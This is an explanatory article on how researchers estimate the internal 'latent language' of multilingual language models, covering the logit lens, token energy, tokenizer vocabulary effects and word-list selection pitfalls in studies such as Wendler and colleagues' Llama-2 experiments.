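# Experimental design pitfalls in studies of the internal language of multilingual language models

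## How a latent-language study goes from a prompt to a curve for each language

A multilingual language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text in any of many languages, although the text it learned from is often mostly English. Researchers have asked which human language, if any, such a model uses between the prompt and the answer. *Do Llamas Work in English?* (Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues, 2024) quotes a popular answer from a 2023 news report, that the machine "thinks in English and translates the conversation at the last moment into Estonian." This idea is called the English pivot, the claim that a model passes through English internally when neither the input nor the output is English. If the claim is true, English habits of grammar, metaphor and even emotional tone could influence what a model writes in every other language. Otherwise, researchers have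 to explain how a model copes so well with languages that barely occur in its training text.

A model's latent language is the language that a study attributes to its internal state. Researchers infer it from long lists of numbers rather than observing it directly, so *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?* (Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut, 2026) treats every such estimate as a diagnostic that may differ between methods.

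In the best-known design, the experimenter gives the model a prompt with one obvious correct answer, converts the model's internal state after each layer into words, and records how probable the correct answer is in English and in the language of the task. Averaging these probabilities over many prompts gives one curve per language across the layers. The usual evidence for an English pivot is an English curve that rises in the middle layers and falls at the end.

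### Tokens, hidden states and the logit lens

A language model works on tokens, the items of a fixed vocabulary. A token may be a whole word, a piece of a word, a single character or a byte. The tokenizer, which developers fix before training, cuts text into tokens. A multilingual model has only one tokenizer, so all its languages share a finite stock of tokens, as *Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) points out. Wendler and colleagues studied Llama-2, a family of models that Meta released in 2023, which has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. When a character is missing from that vocabulary, the tokenizer represents it as raw bytes.

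Inside the model each token becomes a vector, a list of several thousand numbers. This vector then goes through a stack of layers, and every layer adds a correction to it. Write hⱼ for the vector at one token position after layer j. Then

hⱼ = hⱼ₋₁ + fⱼ

where the correction fⱼ depends on the vectors at this position and at all earlier positions. The vector hⱼ is called the hidden state. Its length never changes from the first layer to the last, and the whole method depends on this.

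After the last layer, layer m, the model converts the vector hₘ into a prediction of the next token. It normalises hₘ to a standard size and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix U, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary, so the product is a list of 32,000 scores. The softmax function then raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of them all, which gives every token a probability.

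Since a hidden state in the middle has the same length as one at the end, nothing stops a researcher from putting it through the same final step early:

pⱼ = softmax(U · norm(hⱼ))

This is the logit lens ("logit" is the usual word for a score before the softmax). A pseudonymous blogger, nostalgebraist, introduced it in 2020, and it needs no training of any kind. For j = m the formula gives the model's real prediction. What it gives for an earlier layer is clearest from a derivation by Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*. They write the model's real output as a function of the hidden state at layer j plus everything that later layers will add:

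softmax(U · norm(hⱼ + fⱼ₊₁ + fⱼ₊₂ + … + fₘ))

The logit lens sets those later corrections to zero, so pⱼ is the prediction the model would make if the remaining layers added nothing.

Whether that prediction means anything has to be tested empirically. Layers only add to the vector, so a direction that represents a certain token at the end may well represent something similar a few layers earlier. In GPT-2, where nostalgebraist tried the lens, the decoded predictions approach the final answer fairly steadily with depth. But a network's middle layers could also store information in a form that the final step garbles. In BLOOM and OPT 125M, Belrose and colleagues found that in more than half of the layers the top token was often the input token instead of a prediction of the next one.

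### One prompt through Llama-2

Wendler and colleagues' study, presented at the ACL conference in August 2024, includes a prompt for translating the French word for "flower" into Chinese. The prompt contains no English. It opens with four French words and their Chinese translations: "vertu" and 德, "siège" and 座, "neige" and 雪, "montagne" and 山. It ends with "fleur", the label 中文 (which means "Chinese") and an opening quotation mark, so the only sensible next token is 花.

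The model predicts the next token from the hidden state at that last quotation mark. When Wendler and colleagues applied the logit lens to this state after each layer of the smallest Llama-2 model, the top token was "flower" in middle layers and 花, the correct answer, in the final layer.

To get from this example to a curve, they recorded the probabilities of the Chinese word and its English counterpart at every layer. They chose words that are one token in both languages, so each probability is a single entry in the list of 32,000. They did this for 353 prompts that translate into Chinese (120 from German, 118 from French and 115 from Russian) and averaged the results at each layer. For other target languages, where a word often takes several tokens, they added up the probabilities of all the tokens that could begin it. The two averages need not add up to one, since the rest of the probability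 is on other tokens. They drew no curve for the source language because its probability was zero throughout. The French word "fleur" therefore never appears on the way from French to Chinese, although the English "flower" does.

Wendler and colleagues ran the experiment on all three sizes of Llama-2, with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters and 32, 40 and 80 layers. *Llama 2* (2023), the developers' paper, reports that English makes up 89.70% of the training corpus. Another 8.38% is text whose language the developers' software could not identify, some of it program code. French makes up 0.16% and Chinese 0.13%. Because English dominates the corpus, few models would be more likely to show an English pivot. Wendler and colleagues estimate that the corpus still contains about 2.6 billion tokens of Chinese, which is enough for the model to translate simple nouns.

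The curves were much the same at every model size. In the first half of the layers, neither the Chinese nor the English word had any noticeable probability. The probability of the English word then rose sharply around the middle and declined again, while that of the Chinese word grew slowly, overtook it and rose steeply near the end. Wendler and colleagues divide the 80 layers of the 70-billion-parameter model into three phases using entropy, which measures how widely a probability distribution spreads over its options. An even spread over 32,000 tokens has an entropy of about 15 bits.

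- In layers 1 to 40 the entropy is around 14 bits. The decoded prediction is close to uniform and no language leads.
- In layers 41 to 70 it is only 1 to 2 bits, as if two to four tokens were in the running, and English leads.
- In layers 71 to 80 the entropy stays low and Chinese leads.

The order was the same when the target language was German, French or Russian, and also in a first test on Mistral-7B, which is outside the Llama family. The translation task showed an English stage even for Estonian, although only one of the 99 Estonian test words was a single token in Llama-2's vocabulary. The one exception was a task in which the model only had to repeat a Chinese word, where Chinese rose together with English or ahead of it.

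Wendler and colleagues also drew a two-dimensional map on which the path of each hidden state passes through a cluster of English words before it reaches a cluster of Chinese ones. The map adds little independent support because they computed the distance between a hidden state and a word from the logit-lens probability of that word.

### Translation into English, or concepts that lie near English

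The simplest interpretation of the middle phase is that Llama-2 translates "fleur" into "flower", does the necessary processing in English, and then translates the result into 花. People have instructed models to translate a question into English before answering it, and this often improves the answers. On this interpretation, Llama-2 has learned to do the same without being instructed to.

Wendler and colleagues prefer another reading, in which the middle layers work in an abstract "concept space". The hidden state there represents the idea of a flower along with other information, such as the context and the language the answer should be in. Tokens that can express the idea lie near it, whatever their language, and English tokens lie nearest because so much of the training data was English. The logit lens can only return tokens, so it returns the nearest one, "flower", even though the model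 need not have formed the English word.

The softmax makes this more plausible than it may sound, because it turns small differences in score into large differences in probability. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a hidden state gives "flower" a score of 12 and 花 a score of 9. The ratio of their probabilities is e³, about 20 to 1. On the curve, the state looks entirely English, although its scores only lean that way. Both readings therefore predict the same pair of curves.

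For a decision Wendler and colleagues turned to geometry. The rows of the unembedding matrix do not fill the space of hidden states evenly: in the largest model, a quarter of the principal directions carries half of their variance. A hidden state can thus have a large component in directions that hardly affect any token's score. Later layers can use that component, but it leaves almost no trace in what the logit lens returns. To measure how much of a hidden state does bear on the choice of a token, they defined its token energy E:

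E² = (average squared cosine between the hidden state and the token rows) ÷ (average squared cosine among the token rows themselves)

A token energy of zero means the hidden state is perpendicular to every token, and 100% means it lies as close to the tokens as a typical token does. In the 70-billion-parameter model, token energy stays around 20% until layer 70, then climbs to 30% just as Chinese takes over from English.

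If a state in layer 60 were simply the English word, ready for output, its token energy should resemble that of the last layers, where a Chinese word is ready for output, but these figures show that it doesn't. Most of the state points in directions unrelated to the next token, and this part shrinks somewhat only when the model settles on a Chinese word. Wendler and colleagues conclude that the model's internal common language consists of concepts, with a bias toward English. They still call English a pivot, but only in a semantic sense.

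This is a good argument against the crudest version of the translation reading, but it is weaker support for the concept space. Low token energy means that the hidden state holds a lot besides the next token, but that extra content could be neutral between languages or thoroughly English. Token energy reaches only 30% even in the final phase, when the model is about to output a definite word, so a value of 20% can hardly rule out that a word is present. The ten-point jump at layer 70 is the informative part. Wendler and colleagues concede that they have a limited understanding of how the proposed space is built.

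Researchers still disagree about the role of English in the middle layers. *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?* (2026) cites several groups who concluded that models reason in English there, and contrasts this with the view that the shared space merely has an English bias. It also describes a shared space organised around the predominant language in the training data, which is usually English. If the space is organised that way, a different mix of training text should weaken the English phase. Bayazit and colleagues found a pattern consistent with this. On translation prompts containing no English, English was a strong competitor in Llama-2-7B, a weaker one in Aya-23-8B and weaker still in Apertus-8B, and the latter two models handle more languages well. But the three models also differ in their tokenizers and in much else, so the result can't be attributed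 to the training mix alone.

The 2024 study is best read as the starting point of this line of research. Later studies copied or criticised its prompts and curves, but its percentages and layer numbers come from one family of models, Llama-2, released in 2023. The English phase also appears in newer models. In *Language Defaults Before Content*, Qian and Scherrer (2026) report an English default in the intermediate layers of Gemma 3, Qwen3.5 and Llama-3.1. They found it using both the logit lens and activation patching, which means copying a hidden state from one run of the model into another and observing how the output changes.

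### The designer's choices, and two ways to go wrong

Researchers must make a series of decisions to turn a prompt into a curve for each language. Wendler and colleagues made theirs carefully and explained most of them, so the decisions are easy to list.

1. The model, and with it the tokenizer, which settles which words exist as single tokens. They took Llama-2.
2. The test words. They searched the vocabulary for Chinese words of one token with an English translation of one token, and translated those into the other languages.
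3. The score for a word that needs several tokens. They counted every token that could begin it.
4. The treatment of word beginnings that two languages share. They discarded any word that began with the same token as its English counterpart.
5. The task and the wording of the prompt. They used translation, repetition and filling a gap in a sentence.
6. The candidate languages, meaning the languages the study allows as possible answers, and the way of summarising their probabilities. They plotted two, English and the target language.
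7. The tool that reads the hidden state. They used the plain logit lens and rejected the tuned lens, a fitted lens that first transforms the hidden state by a map estimated from a text corpus.
8. Whether to stop at reading hidden states or also to change them and look at the effect. They stopped at reading.

Any of these decisions can affect English and the other language unequally, and then the gap between their curves reflects the design as well as the model. This bias can favor either language.

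A manufactured pivot is an English curve that rises because of the study's design, even though the model does not pass through English in the sense the study claims. For example, Wendler and colleagues removed a pair from their data in which translation software had rendered "photograph" in French as "photographier". Both words can begin with the token "photo", so if they had kept the pair, all the probability on "photo" would have counted as English even when the model was going to produce the French word. The lens can have a similar effect. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, Belrose and colleagues found that the logit lens systematically gives some vocabulary items much more probability than the final layer does (4 to 5 bits in most layers, on their measure). They did not separate the items by language, but if the favoured items in some model were English words, its English curve would rise on any prompt.

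A hidden pivot is the opposite error: the model passes through English, but the English curve stays low. A short list of accepted answers can cause this. If a middle layer decodes to "blossom" and the study counts only "flower", the English goes unrecorded. The tuned lens can hide a pivot more subtly. Its developers train it to turn each middle state into the model's final prediction, which is Chinese for a prompt with a Chinese answer. Wendler and colleagues avoided it because they expected this training to remove the signal they were looking for.

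Bayazit and colleagues later compared the two lenses on open-ended questions in ten languages other than English. The logit lens gave English a large share of the probability, and the tuned lens moved that share toward the language of the question. They suggest that the tuned lens may partly erase evidence of English, in which case its low English curve would hide a real pivot. The same gap would also appear if the logit lens exaggerated English, and the pivot in its high curve would then be an artifact of the lens. Comparing the curves cannot settle which explanation is right, because there is no independent record of the latent language to check them against. The text used to fit a lens can also affect the result. In an experiment from *Sparse Readout Prism* (2026), two lenses of the same kind, one fitted on English text and the other on Chinese text, were applied to identical hidden states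 from a Qwen model. For 39 of 80 prompts, the top token was in Latin script with the English-fitted lens and in Chinese script with the Chinese-fitted lens.

Whether a study makes either error depends on what it claims. A curve in which "flower" leads from layer 41 to layer 70 may be sound evidence that the model's concepts lie closer to English words than to Chinese ones. But the same curve could be a manufactured pivot if the study presents it as proof that the model translated "fleur" into English.

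## How the tokenizer's vocabulary favours English

The logit lens can only return tokens from the model's vocabulary, and Llama-2's vocabulary contains thousands of whole English words but very few whole Estonian ones. An English word can therefore rank first in a middle layer even if the hidden state is not biased towards English.

### How English words get tokens of their own

Most current tokenizers use byte-pair encoding. This procedure starts with a sample of text and a vocabulary of single characters or bytes. It finds the two neighbouring tokens that occur together most often, adds the joined pair to the vocabulary, and merges the pair wherever it occurs in the sample. It repeats these steps until the vocabulary reaches a size the developers set in advance. In English text, "t" and "h" merge early, "the" follows soon after, and common nouns such as "flower" become tokens thousands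 of steps later.

All languages in the sample share a limited number of vocabulary entries. If most of the sample is English, even a fairly rare English word can occur more often than an everyday Estonian one, so the English word gets its own token while the Estonian word is split into several. If a script hardly occurs in the sample, the tokenizer may learn no merges for it and then encode each character as two or three separate bytes.

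The usual measure of this is the number of tokens per word, which researchers call fertility. Ovcharov (2026), in *The Tokenizer Tax Across 24 European Languages*, measured it on translations of the same sentences, so differences in content could not affect the comparison. Averaged over six tokenizers, English took 1.23 tokens per word, French 1.52, German 1.76, Estonian 2.78 and Greek 3.09. Somide (2026), in *The African Language Tax*, made similar counts for African languages, with English and French for comparison. Some of them appear here, by the model that uses each tokenizer:

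| Tokens per word | GPT-5 | Llama 3.1 | Gemma 4 | Qwen 3 | BLOOM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.22 | 1.23 | 1.23 | 1.25 | 1.24 |
| French | 1.44 | 1.70 | 1.50 | 1.71 | 1.29 |
| Swahili | 1.87 | 2.46 | 2.08 | 2.51 | 1.60 |
| Amharic | 8.97 | 11.91 | 3.04 | 6.45 | 7.91 |

Both papers are single-author preprints from companies, but their English figures agree to within a few hundredths, and anyone with the tokenizers can repeat the counts.

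Gubler (2026) warns in *Tokka-Bench* that tokens-per-word figures are not strictly comparable between languages, because a "word" is not the same unit everywhere. As Somide points out, a Swahili or Zulu word can express what takes a whole clause in English, so some of the extra tokens reflect extra content. Comparing tokenizers within one language is safer because only the tokenizer changes. Amharic, for example, takes 11.91 tokens per word with Llama 3.1 and 3.04 with Gemma 4.

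Vocabulary size is a poor guide to how a tokenizer treats a particular language. Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek-V3 both have about 128,000 tokens, yet in Ovcharov's examples Llama 3.3 splits the Ukrainian word for "responsibility" into four tokens and DeepSeek-V3 splits it into eight. Gubler likewise concludes that how developers allocate a vocabulary matters more than its size. Researchers who extend a latent-language study to a new model therefore need to recount the tokens for their test languages.

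### One row for many words

The lens can never return a word that has no row in the unembedding matrix. For example, if a tokenizer splits "lill", the Estonian word for "flower", into "li" and "ll", the lens can return at most "li".

The row for "li" also has to work for every other word that begins with this token. In its simplest form, training changes each row by a small step after each prediction:

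change in uₜ = η · (yₜ − pₜ) · h

Here uₜ is the row for token t, h is the normalised final hidden state, and pₜ is the model's probability for t. The value of yₜ is 1 if t came next and 0 if it didn't, and η is the step size. A row therefore accumulates the hidden states that come just before its token. For "flower" these are mostly states about flowers. For "li" they are the states that come before "lill", but also before "linn" (town), "lind" (bird), "liha" (meat) and any French or Italian word that starts with the same token, even though the meanings of these words are unrelated.

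Suppose, using invented numbers, that a middle-layer state contains the idea of a flower but no information about language. It gives the row for "flower" a score of 6, and would give "lill" the same score if that word had its own row. But "lill" shares the row for "li" with two other equally common words, both unrelated to flowers, whose own rows would score 0. If the shared row is the average of the three words' rows, its score is (6 + 0 + 0) ÷ 3 = 2. After the softmax, the gap of 4 becomes a ratio of e⁴, or about 55 to 1 in favour of English. English leads even though none of the computation is in English, and the two words would tie if the tokenizer had a token for "lill". If ten words shared the row instead of three, the lead would be about 220 to 1.

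The toy case also reproduces the end of the usual curve. To output "lill", the model has to compute at some point that the next token is "li". Once the later layers have added this spelling information, the score for "li" jumps and Estonian overtakes English, so an observer would see an English phase followed by an Estonian one.

The strength of the effect depends on how many unrelated words share a fragment, which varies enormously. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *What Language Do Non-English-Centric Large Language Models Think in?*, applied the logit lens to Llama-2 while it translated the French word "préparation" into Chinese. The middle layers favoured "prepar", a fragment of an English word. Nearly all words that begin with "prepar" concern preparation, so its row can represent the idea almost as well as a whole word's row could. By contrast, the byte 0xE5, which comes first when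 a tokenizer has to spell the Chinese character 准 in bytes, also begins 4,095 other characters, so its row can hardly represent any of their meanings.

This argument shows that an English lead can arise without any English processing, but it doesn't show that the lead in Llama-2 arose this way. Wendler and colleagues' Chinese experiment is evidence that fragments are not the whole explanation, because English still led when every test word was a single token in both languages. But a single Chinese character is often also a fragment of longer words. 花 means "flower", but it also begins 花生 (peanut) and 花费 (to spend), and wherever the vocabulary has no token for the longer word, the row for 花 must work for that word too. In English, nearly all the longer words that begin with "flower" are about flowers. *Beyond English-Centric LLMs* (Zhong, Cheng and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of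 the Japanese work, used two-character words partly because the meaning of a single character is often unclear. The Chinese result therefore weakens the fragment explanation without ruling it out.

### The effect of having a token

*Causal Estimation of Tokenisation Bias* (Lesci, Meister and colleagues, 2025) provides direct evidence that models give a string a higher probability when it has its own token. An ideal model would give "hello" the same probability whether the tokenizer kept it whole or split it into "he" and "llo", and the paper measures how far real models depart from this.

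Strings with their own token are more common than strings without one, so a difference in probability between them might only reflect their frequency. Researchers also can't compare two ways of splitting the same word in one model, because the model saw only one of them in training.

Byte-pair encoding makes it possible to avoid this problem because it adds tokens in a ranked order and stops at an arbitrary size. With a limit of 32,000, the last few strings to get a token hardly differ from the next few candidates. Lesci and colleagues ran the procedure past the limit to see which strings would have come next. They then trained models with the ordinary vocabulary and recorded the average log-probability of strings in a window of 5,000 around the cutoff. If having a token made no difference, the log-probability would change smoothly with rank, so any sudden drop at the cutoff is the effect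 of the missing token. Economists call this method a regression discontinuity design.

In a model with 57 million parameters, strings just inside the cutoff had an average log-probability of −7.72, compared with −10.60 for strings just outside. This gap of 2.88 means that losing a token made a string about 17 times less probable. The gap was about 1, or a factor of 2.7, in models with 340 million and 850 million parameters, so the effect did not clearly shrink with size at the upper end. During training, the gap dropped sharply in the first 2,000 steps and then slowly widened again.

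A latent-language study could not simply apply these factors as a correction. Lesci and colleagues trained mostly small models, and only on English. They also measured probabilities at the model's output, whereas a lens reads the middle layers. And they scored the whole string, so a word split into two pieces scored well only if both pieces were probable. Wendler and colleagues counted only the possible first tokens, which should make the penalty smaller, because the first piece of a word is always at least as probable as the whole word. The experiment does establish that, among strings that are about equally common, those with their own token get more probability. Lesci and colleagues suggest that this could make models less likely to produce low-resource languages, but they did not test it.

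### Long rows and frequent tokens

The rows could also favour English through their length. A token's score is the length of its row times the length of the hidden state times the cosine of the angle between them. If two rows make the same acute angle with the state, the longer row gets the higher score. English tokens occur often in training, so if frequent tokens had longer rows, English would have an advantage.

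The evidence on row length is mixed. *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (2026) plots row length against token frequency in English text for OLMo-1B, early in its training. Rows get longer with frequency up to about 10,000 occurrences and shorter after that. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) reports that tokens less likely to be generated tend to have longer rows, which would help rare tokens instead.

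Frequency also affects the direction of the rows. According to *Understanding Token Probability Encoding in Output Embeddings* (2024), the rows share a direction that encodes the logarithm of each token's average probability. A hidden state with a component along that direction raises the scores of all frequent tokens at once. This may partly explain why, in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025), the top token in early layers was usually one of the ten most frequent in the corpus. In a mostly English corpus, those are punctuation marks and words like "the" and "of". A study that classifies each layer's top token by language could therefore count "the" as evidence of English. Comparing "flower" with 花 instead would avoid this particular mistake.

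All these measurements concern frequency rather than language, so they make an English advantage plausible without demonstrating one. Such an advantage would be roughly the same for every prompt, so it could not explain why "flower" appears for a prompt about a flower and "snow" for a prompt about snow. At most, it could favour "flower" over 花 once the state already represents a flower. To measure this effect, a researcher can compute each token's average score at each layer over many prompts with unrelated answers, then subtract that average from the token's score on the prompt of interest. If English still leads, neither the length of the rows nor token frequency is the reason.

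### Three models with different amounts of Japanese

If Llama-2 favours English internally because it was trained mostly on English text, a model trained on more Japanese should show more Japanese internally. Zhong and colleagues tested this with three 13-billion-parameter models. Llama-2's training text was about 0.1% Japanese. Swallow is a Llama-2 model trained further on text that was 90% Japanese and 10% English. LLM-jp-3 was trained from scratch on roughly equal amounts of Japanese and English.

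One study used 166 words in English, French, Japanese and Chinese, chosen so that the Japanese and Chinese forms differed. In one task, the models were given a description in Japanese and had to supply the missing word. Llama-2 showed English in its middle layers. Swallow showed both English and Japanese, with English generally more prominent. LLM-jp-3 showed mainly Japanese from early on and very little English.

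The three also differed when they translated from French into Chinese. LLM-jp-3 mostly favoured one latent language at a time, often Japanese, while Swallow mixed Japanese with English. In LLM-jp-3, the language closer to the source tended to rise first, then the one closer to the target, and then the target itself. Models specialised in Chinese behaved similarly. The French results are less clear because some English test words are also French words.

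So multilingual models do not necessarily have an English phase. This fits the idea that the shared space lies closest to whichever language dominates the training text. But the Japanese models also have larger vocabularies than Llama-2. Llama-2 has 32,000 tokens, Swallow has 43,176, and LLM-jp v2.0, which Zhong and colleagues tested in the 2024 version, has 96,867. If the additional tokens include many Japanese words, Japanese words need fewer tokens in Swallow and LLM-jp than in Llama-2. That alone could raise the Japanese curve. The score that Zhong and colleagues used could raise it further, because it multiplies the probabilities of all the tokens in a word.

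A comparison of prompts within a single model suggests that vocabulary is not the only factor. In LLM-jp v2.0, Japanese was well ahead of English in the middle layers when the answer was Chinese, but English was ahead of Japanese when the answer was French. The vocabulary was the same for both, so a fixed preference for certain tokens cannot produce the switch. Shared spelling could contribute to it, however, since the Japanese and Chinese words for "music", 音楽 and 音乐, begin with the same character.

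When Zhong and colleagues asked in Japanese for the official language of "our country", Llama-2 wrongly answered 英語 ("English"), while Swallow and LLM-jp-3 answered 日本語 ("Japanese"). A shortage of Japanese tokens is unlikely to have caused the mistake, because 英語 is itself a Japanese word. The mistake looks more like an assumption learned from American text. Their 49 questions of this kind showed a similar pattern in the middle layers, but this is evidence of which country the model defaults to and only indirectly of the language it uses.

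### Separating vocabulary from training text

Correlations across languages cannot isolate the tokenizer's effect, since a language with little text on the web usually has both few tokens in the vocabulary and little training data. Research on accuracy has the same problem. In *The Token Tax*, Lundin, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared ten models on exam questions in 16 African languages and found that accuracy fell as tokens per word rose in all 50 combinations of model and subject. Only 12 of these trends remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, and Lundin and colleagues say they cannot separate the effect of the tokenizer from that of the training data. Somide found no correlation between relative token cost and GPT-4o's accuracy in 15 African languages, and also names training data as a likely confounder.

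An experiment could separate the effects of the vocabulary and the training text by training four models, two on mostly English text and two on a balanced mixture of languages. In each pair, one model would use a tokenizer built from English text and the other a tokenizer built from balanced text. If the vocabulary causes the English phase, the balanced tokenizer should weaken it even when the training text is mostly English. If the training text causes it, the phase should persist with either tokenizer and weaken when the training text is balanced. The model trained on balanced text with an English tokenizer would be the most informative, because a strong English phase in that model could not come from training on mostly English text.

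Some of the models needed for this experiment already exist. In *Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models*, Meister, Altıntaş and Bosselut trained models with 1.27 billion parameters on the same mixture of 31 languages and changed only the tokenizer. Four of their tokenizers differ only in the languages used to build them: English alone, the 6 or 21 languages with the most training text, or all 31. The models are public, so a researcher could run the same translation prompts through all four and compare the curves. In *TokSuite*, Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2025) released fourteen more suitable models, identical except for their tokenizers. Researchers would have to train more models to vary the training text as well. Small models may also translate too poorly to give clean curves, and the 1.27-billion-parameter models were trained on only 9.2 billion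 tokens, compared with about two trillion for Llama-2.

Changing the tokenizer also affects how well the model learns a language, not just the list of possible answers. Meister and colleagues found that leaving a language out of the tokenizer's sample made the model worse at predicting text in that language, for every language they studied. A model that receives Korean in tiny pieces might come to depend more on English. The tokenizer would then cause the English curve to rise, but the rise would reflect a real change inside the model.

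Comparing words that are single tokens under both tokenizers with words that are split under only one can help to tell these possibilities apart. If English gains only on the words that lost their token, the missing rows are the likely cause. If it gains equally on the words that kept theirs, the change is probably in the hidden states.

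## Choosing test words that are single tokens

Comparing whole English words with fragments of Estonian ones favours English before the model has computed anything. Researchers can reduce this bias by testing only words that are single tokens in both languages.

Using single-token test words simplifies measurement because the logit lens gives their probabilities directly. If a word takes three tokens, the lens shows only the probability of the first, because the model predicts the second only after receiving the first. The first token can also be ambiguous. For example, "an" is common in English, French and German text, so a high probability for "an" would not identify the language.

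### From 32,000 tokens to 139 words

Wendler and colleagues searched Llama-2's vocabulary of 32,000 tokens for Chinese words and kept the 139 that have a single-token English translation. Chinese suited this search because it has many single-token words and does not put spaces between words.

They then used the translation program DeepL to get German, French and Russian versions. They gave DeepL each word together with a sentence containing it, so that it could choose the right sense of an ambiguous word, and dropped words whose translation in the sentence did not match the translation on its own. They also dropped words that begin with the same token as their English counterpart. But they did not require the translations to be single tokens. These are the counts for the repetition task, in which the model copies a word from the prompt, along with those for a smaller test on Estonian:

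| Language | Test words | Single tokens | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 139 | 139 | 100% |
| French | 56 | 31 | 55% |
| German | 104 | 45 | 43% |
| Russian | 115 | 15 | 13% |
| Estonian | 99 | 1 | 1% |

All 132 words in the English version of the task are single tokens.

A list like this only fits the tokenizer it came from. Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025), in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, chose words that vary in their number of tokens and counted them for four models. Their counts cover 75 English words and 64 words in each of the other languages. The number of single-token words differs widely between models:

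| Single-token words | Llama-3.1 | Gemma 2 | Mixtral | Aya-23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English (of 75) | 55 | 66 | 65 | 59 |
| Mandarin (of 64) | 35 | 50 | 0 | 47 |
| French (of 64) | 20 | 39 | 21 | 32 |
| Dutch (of 64) | 19 | 34 | 17 | 29 |
| German (of 64) | 17 | 33 | 15 | 20 |

The zero for Mixtral is suspicious because the Mandarin list includes one-character words such as 水 (water) and 手 (hand). Some tokenizers put a space marker before any text, and if the vocabulary has no token that joins the marker to a Chinese character, the marker counts as an extra token. This may have happened here, in which case the 22 Mandarin words with a count of two are really single tokens in Mixtral.

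A space before a word can change its token count in other languages too. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024) point out in *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis* that Llama-3's vocabulary has a token for "llama" with a space before it but none without. Researchers should therefore count a word's tokens in the position where it would appear in the prompt. In Wendler and colleagues' translation prompts, for example, the answer follows a quotation mark with no space.

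### What the word lists leave out

Tokenizers give whole tokens to frequent strings, so single-token words are mostly common and short. *Different Tokenization Schemes Lead to Comparable Performance in Spanish Number Agreement* (2024) found that single-token Spanish plurals were significantly more frequent than plurals the tokenizer had split. The language model it tested also made better predictions for more frequent nouns. So if single-token words behave differently from other words inside a model, their frequency may be the reason.

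The words on Wendler and colleagues' list are also mostly nouns, and English may be easier to find for nouns than for other words. Schut and colleagues had each of their four models write 720 sentences and used the logit lens to check whether each word's English equivalent appeared. It often did for nouns and verbs, but in Llama-3.1 and Aya-23 it rarely did for prepositions, determiners and conjunctions. An English phase for "flower" is therefore poor evidence that the model also goes through English for "of" or "and".

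A different measurement did find English function words in the middle layers. Qian and Scherrer added up the probability of all function words that exist only in English, so they needed no list of nouns. For prompts that pair English with Norwegian Nynorsk, this sum rose from 0.012 at layer 16 to 0.47 at layer 22, then fell to 0.03 by layer 33. But English was already in the prompts, so its appearance is less surprising. The sum also counts these function words even when they don't translate the word the model was about to produce.

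Requiring a single-token English translation excludes some concepts. The Chinese word 孝, for example, is excluded because its usual translation, "filial piety", is two words. The test words therefore favour concepts that English expresses in a single short word, and these may be the concepts for which an English word appears most readily.

The lists are also shorter than the number of prompts suggests. Wendler and colleagues averaged over 353 prompts for translation into Chinese, but these have at most 139 different answers, because the same word can appear once for each source language. If all prompts for the same word behaved identically, the correct confidence interval would be about √(353 ÷ 139) = 1.6 times as wide as one that treats the prompts as independent. An activation-patching experiment in *Separating Tongue from Thought* (2024) used 200 pairs of prompts built from 41 source concepts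 and 38 target concepts. Bayazit and colleagues used 16,146 translation prompts, which is consistent with 69 concepts translated into nine languages from 26 others (69 × 9 × 26). Researchers can account for this repetition by resampling words instead of prompts when they compute confidence intervals.

### Errors in both directions

In the German, French and Russian experiments, only the English words are guaranteed to be single tokens. In the German repetition task, 59 of the 104 German words have no single token, so the lens has to detect them by their first pieces, while every English counterpart has its own row in the unembedding matrix. This makes English easier to detect and could make it look like a pivot when it isn't one. Estimates by Lesci and colleagues suggest that the advantage of having a token extends beyond strings near the vocabulary cutoff.

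When both words must be single tokens, as in the Chinese experiment, English loses this advantage. But the sample then contains only Chinese words that have their own tokens. These words appeared often as single units in the training data, so the model may have learned to go from the concept to the Chinese word with little help from English. It may depend more on English for rarer words, which appeared only in pieces. In that case, the Chinese curves would understate how much the model uses English as a pivot in ordinary Chinese text.

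The Chinese list also favours nouns and concepts with short English names, which could raise the English curve instead. The net effect of the selection is unknown.

### The Chinese repetition exception

When Llama-2 repeats a Chinese word, the probability of that word rises at least as fast as that of its English translation. When it repeats a German, French or Russian word, the probability of the English word rises first, although the other language appears earlier than in the other tasks. Wendler and colleagues suggest that tokenization may be the reason, since all the Chinese words are single tokens and many of the others are not. They conclude that the detour through English seems less pronounced when a language has its own tokens.

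Their own Estonian results count against this explanation. Estonian has the fewest single-token words, only one out of 99, so it should show the longest detour. But in the repetition task, the Estonian probability exceeded the English one by the middle layers, and the language Estonian most resembled was Chinese, which has the most single-token words. They ran this test only on the smallest Llama-2 model.

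Bayazit and colleagues offer another reason why repetition may differ from other tasks. The answer is already in the prompt, so the model can copy its form without finding a word for a concept. In Llama-2, Aya-23 and Apertus, they found that the late layers gave sharper and higher probabilities to the prompt's language when the model copied a word than when it filled a gap in a sentence.

Copying alone cannot explain the pattern, however, because the German words are in the prompt too. Llama-2 may process common German nouns through their meanings, which also activate the English words, but copy many Estonian words without activating their meanings. This would fit its poor Estonian, since the smallest Llama-2 model had a success rate of 0% after the last layer in the gap-filling task. But it would not explain the Chinese results, because the model handles Chinese much better. Researchers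 could test the idea by having the model repeat invented words. If English appears because a word activates a meaning, it should not appear for words that have none.

### English leads even when both words are single tokens

In the translation and gap-filling tasks, the probability of the English word still rises first in all three sizes of Llama-2, even though the Chinese words are single tokens too. This is the strongest evidence that token count doesn't explain the whole English phase, although characters such as 花 also serve as fragments of longer words.

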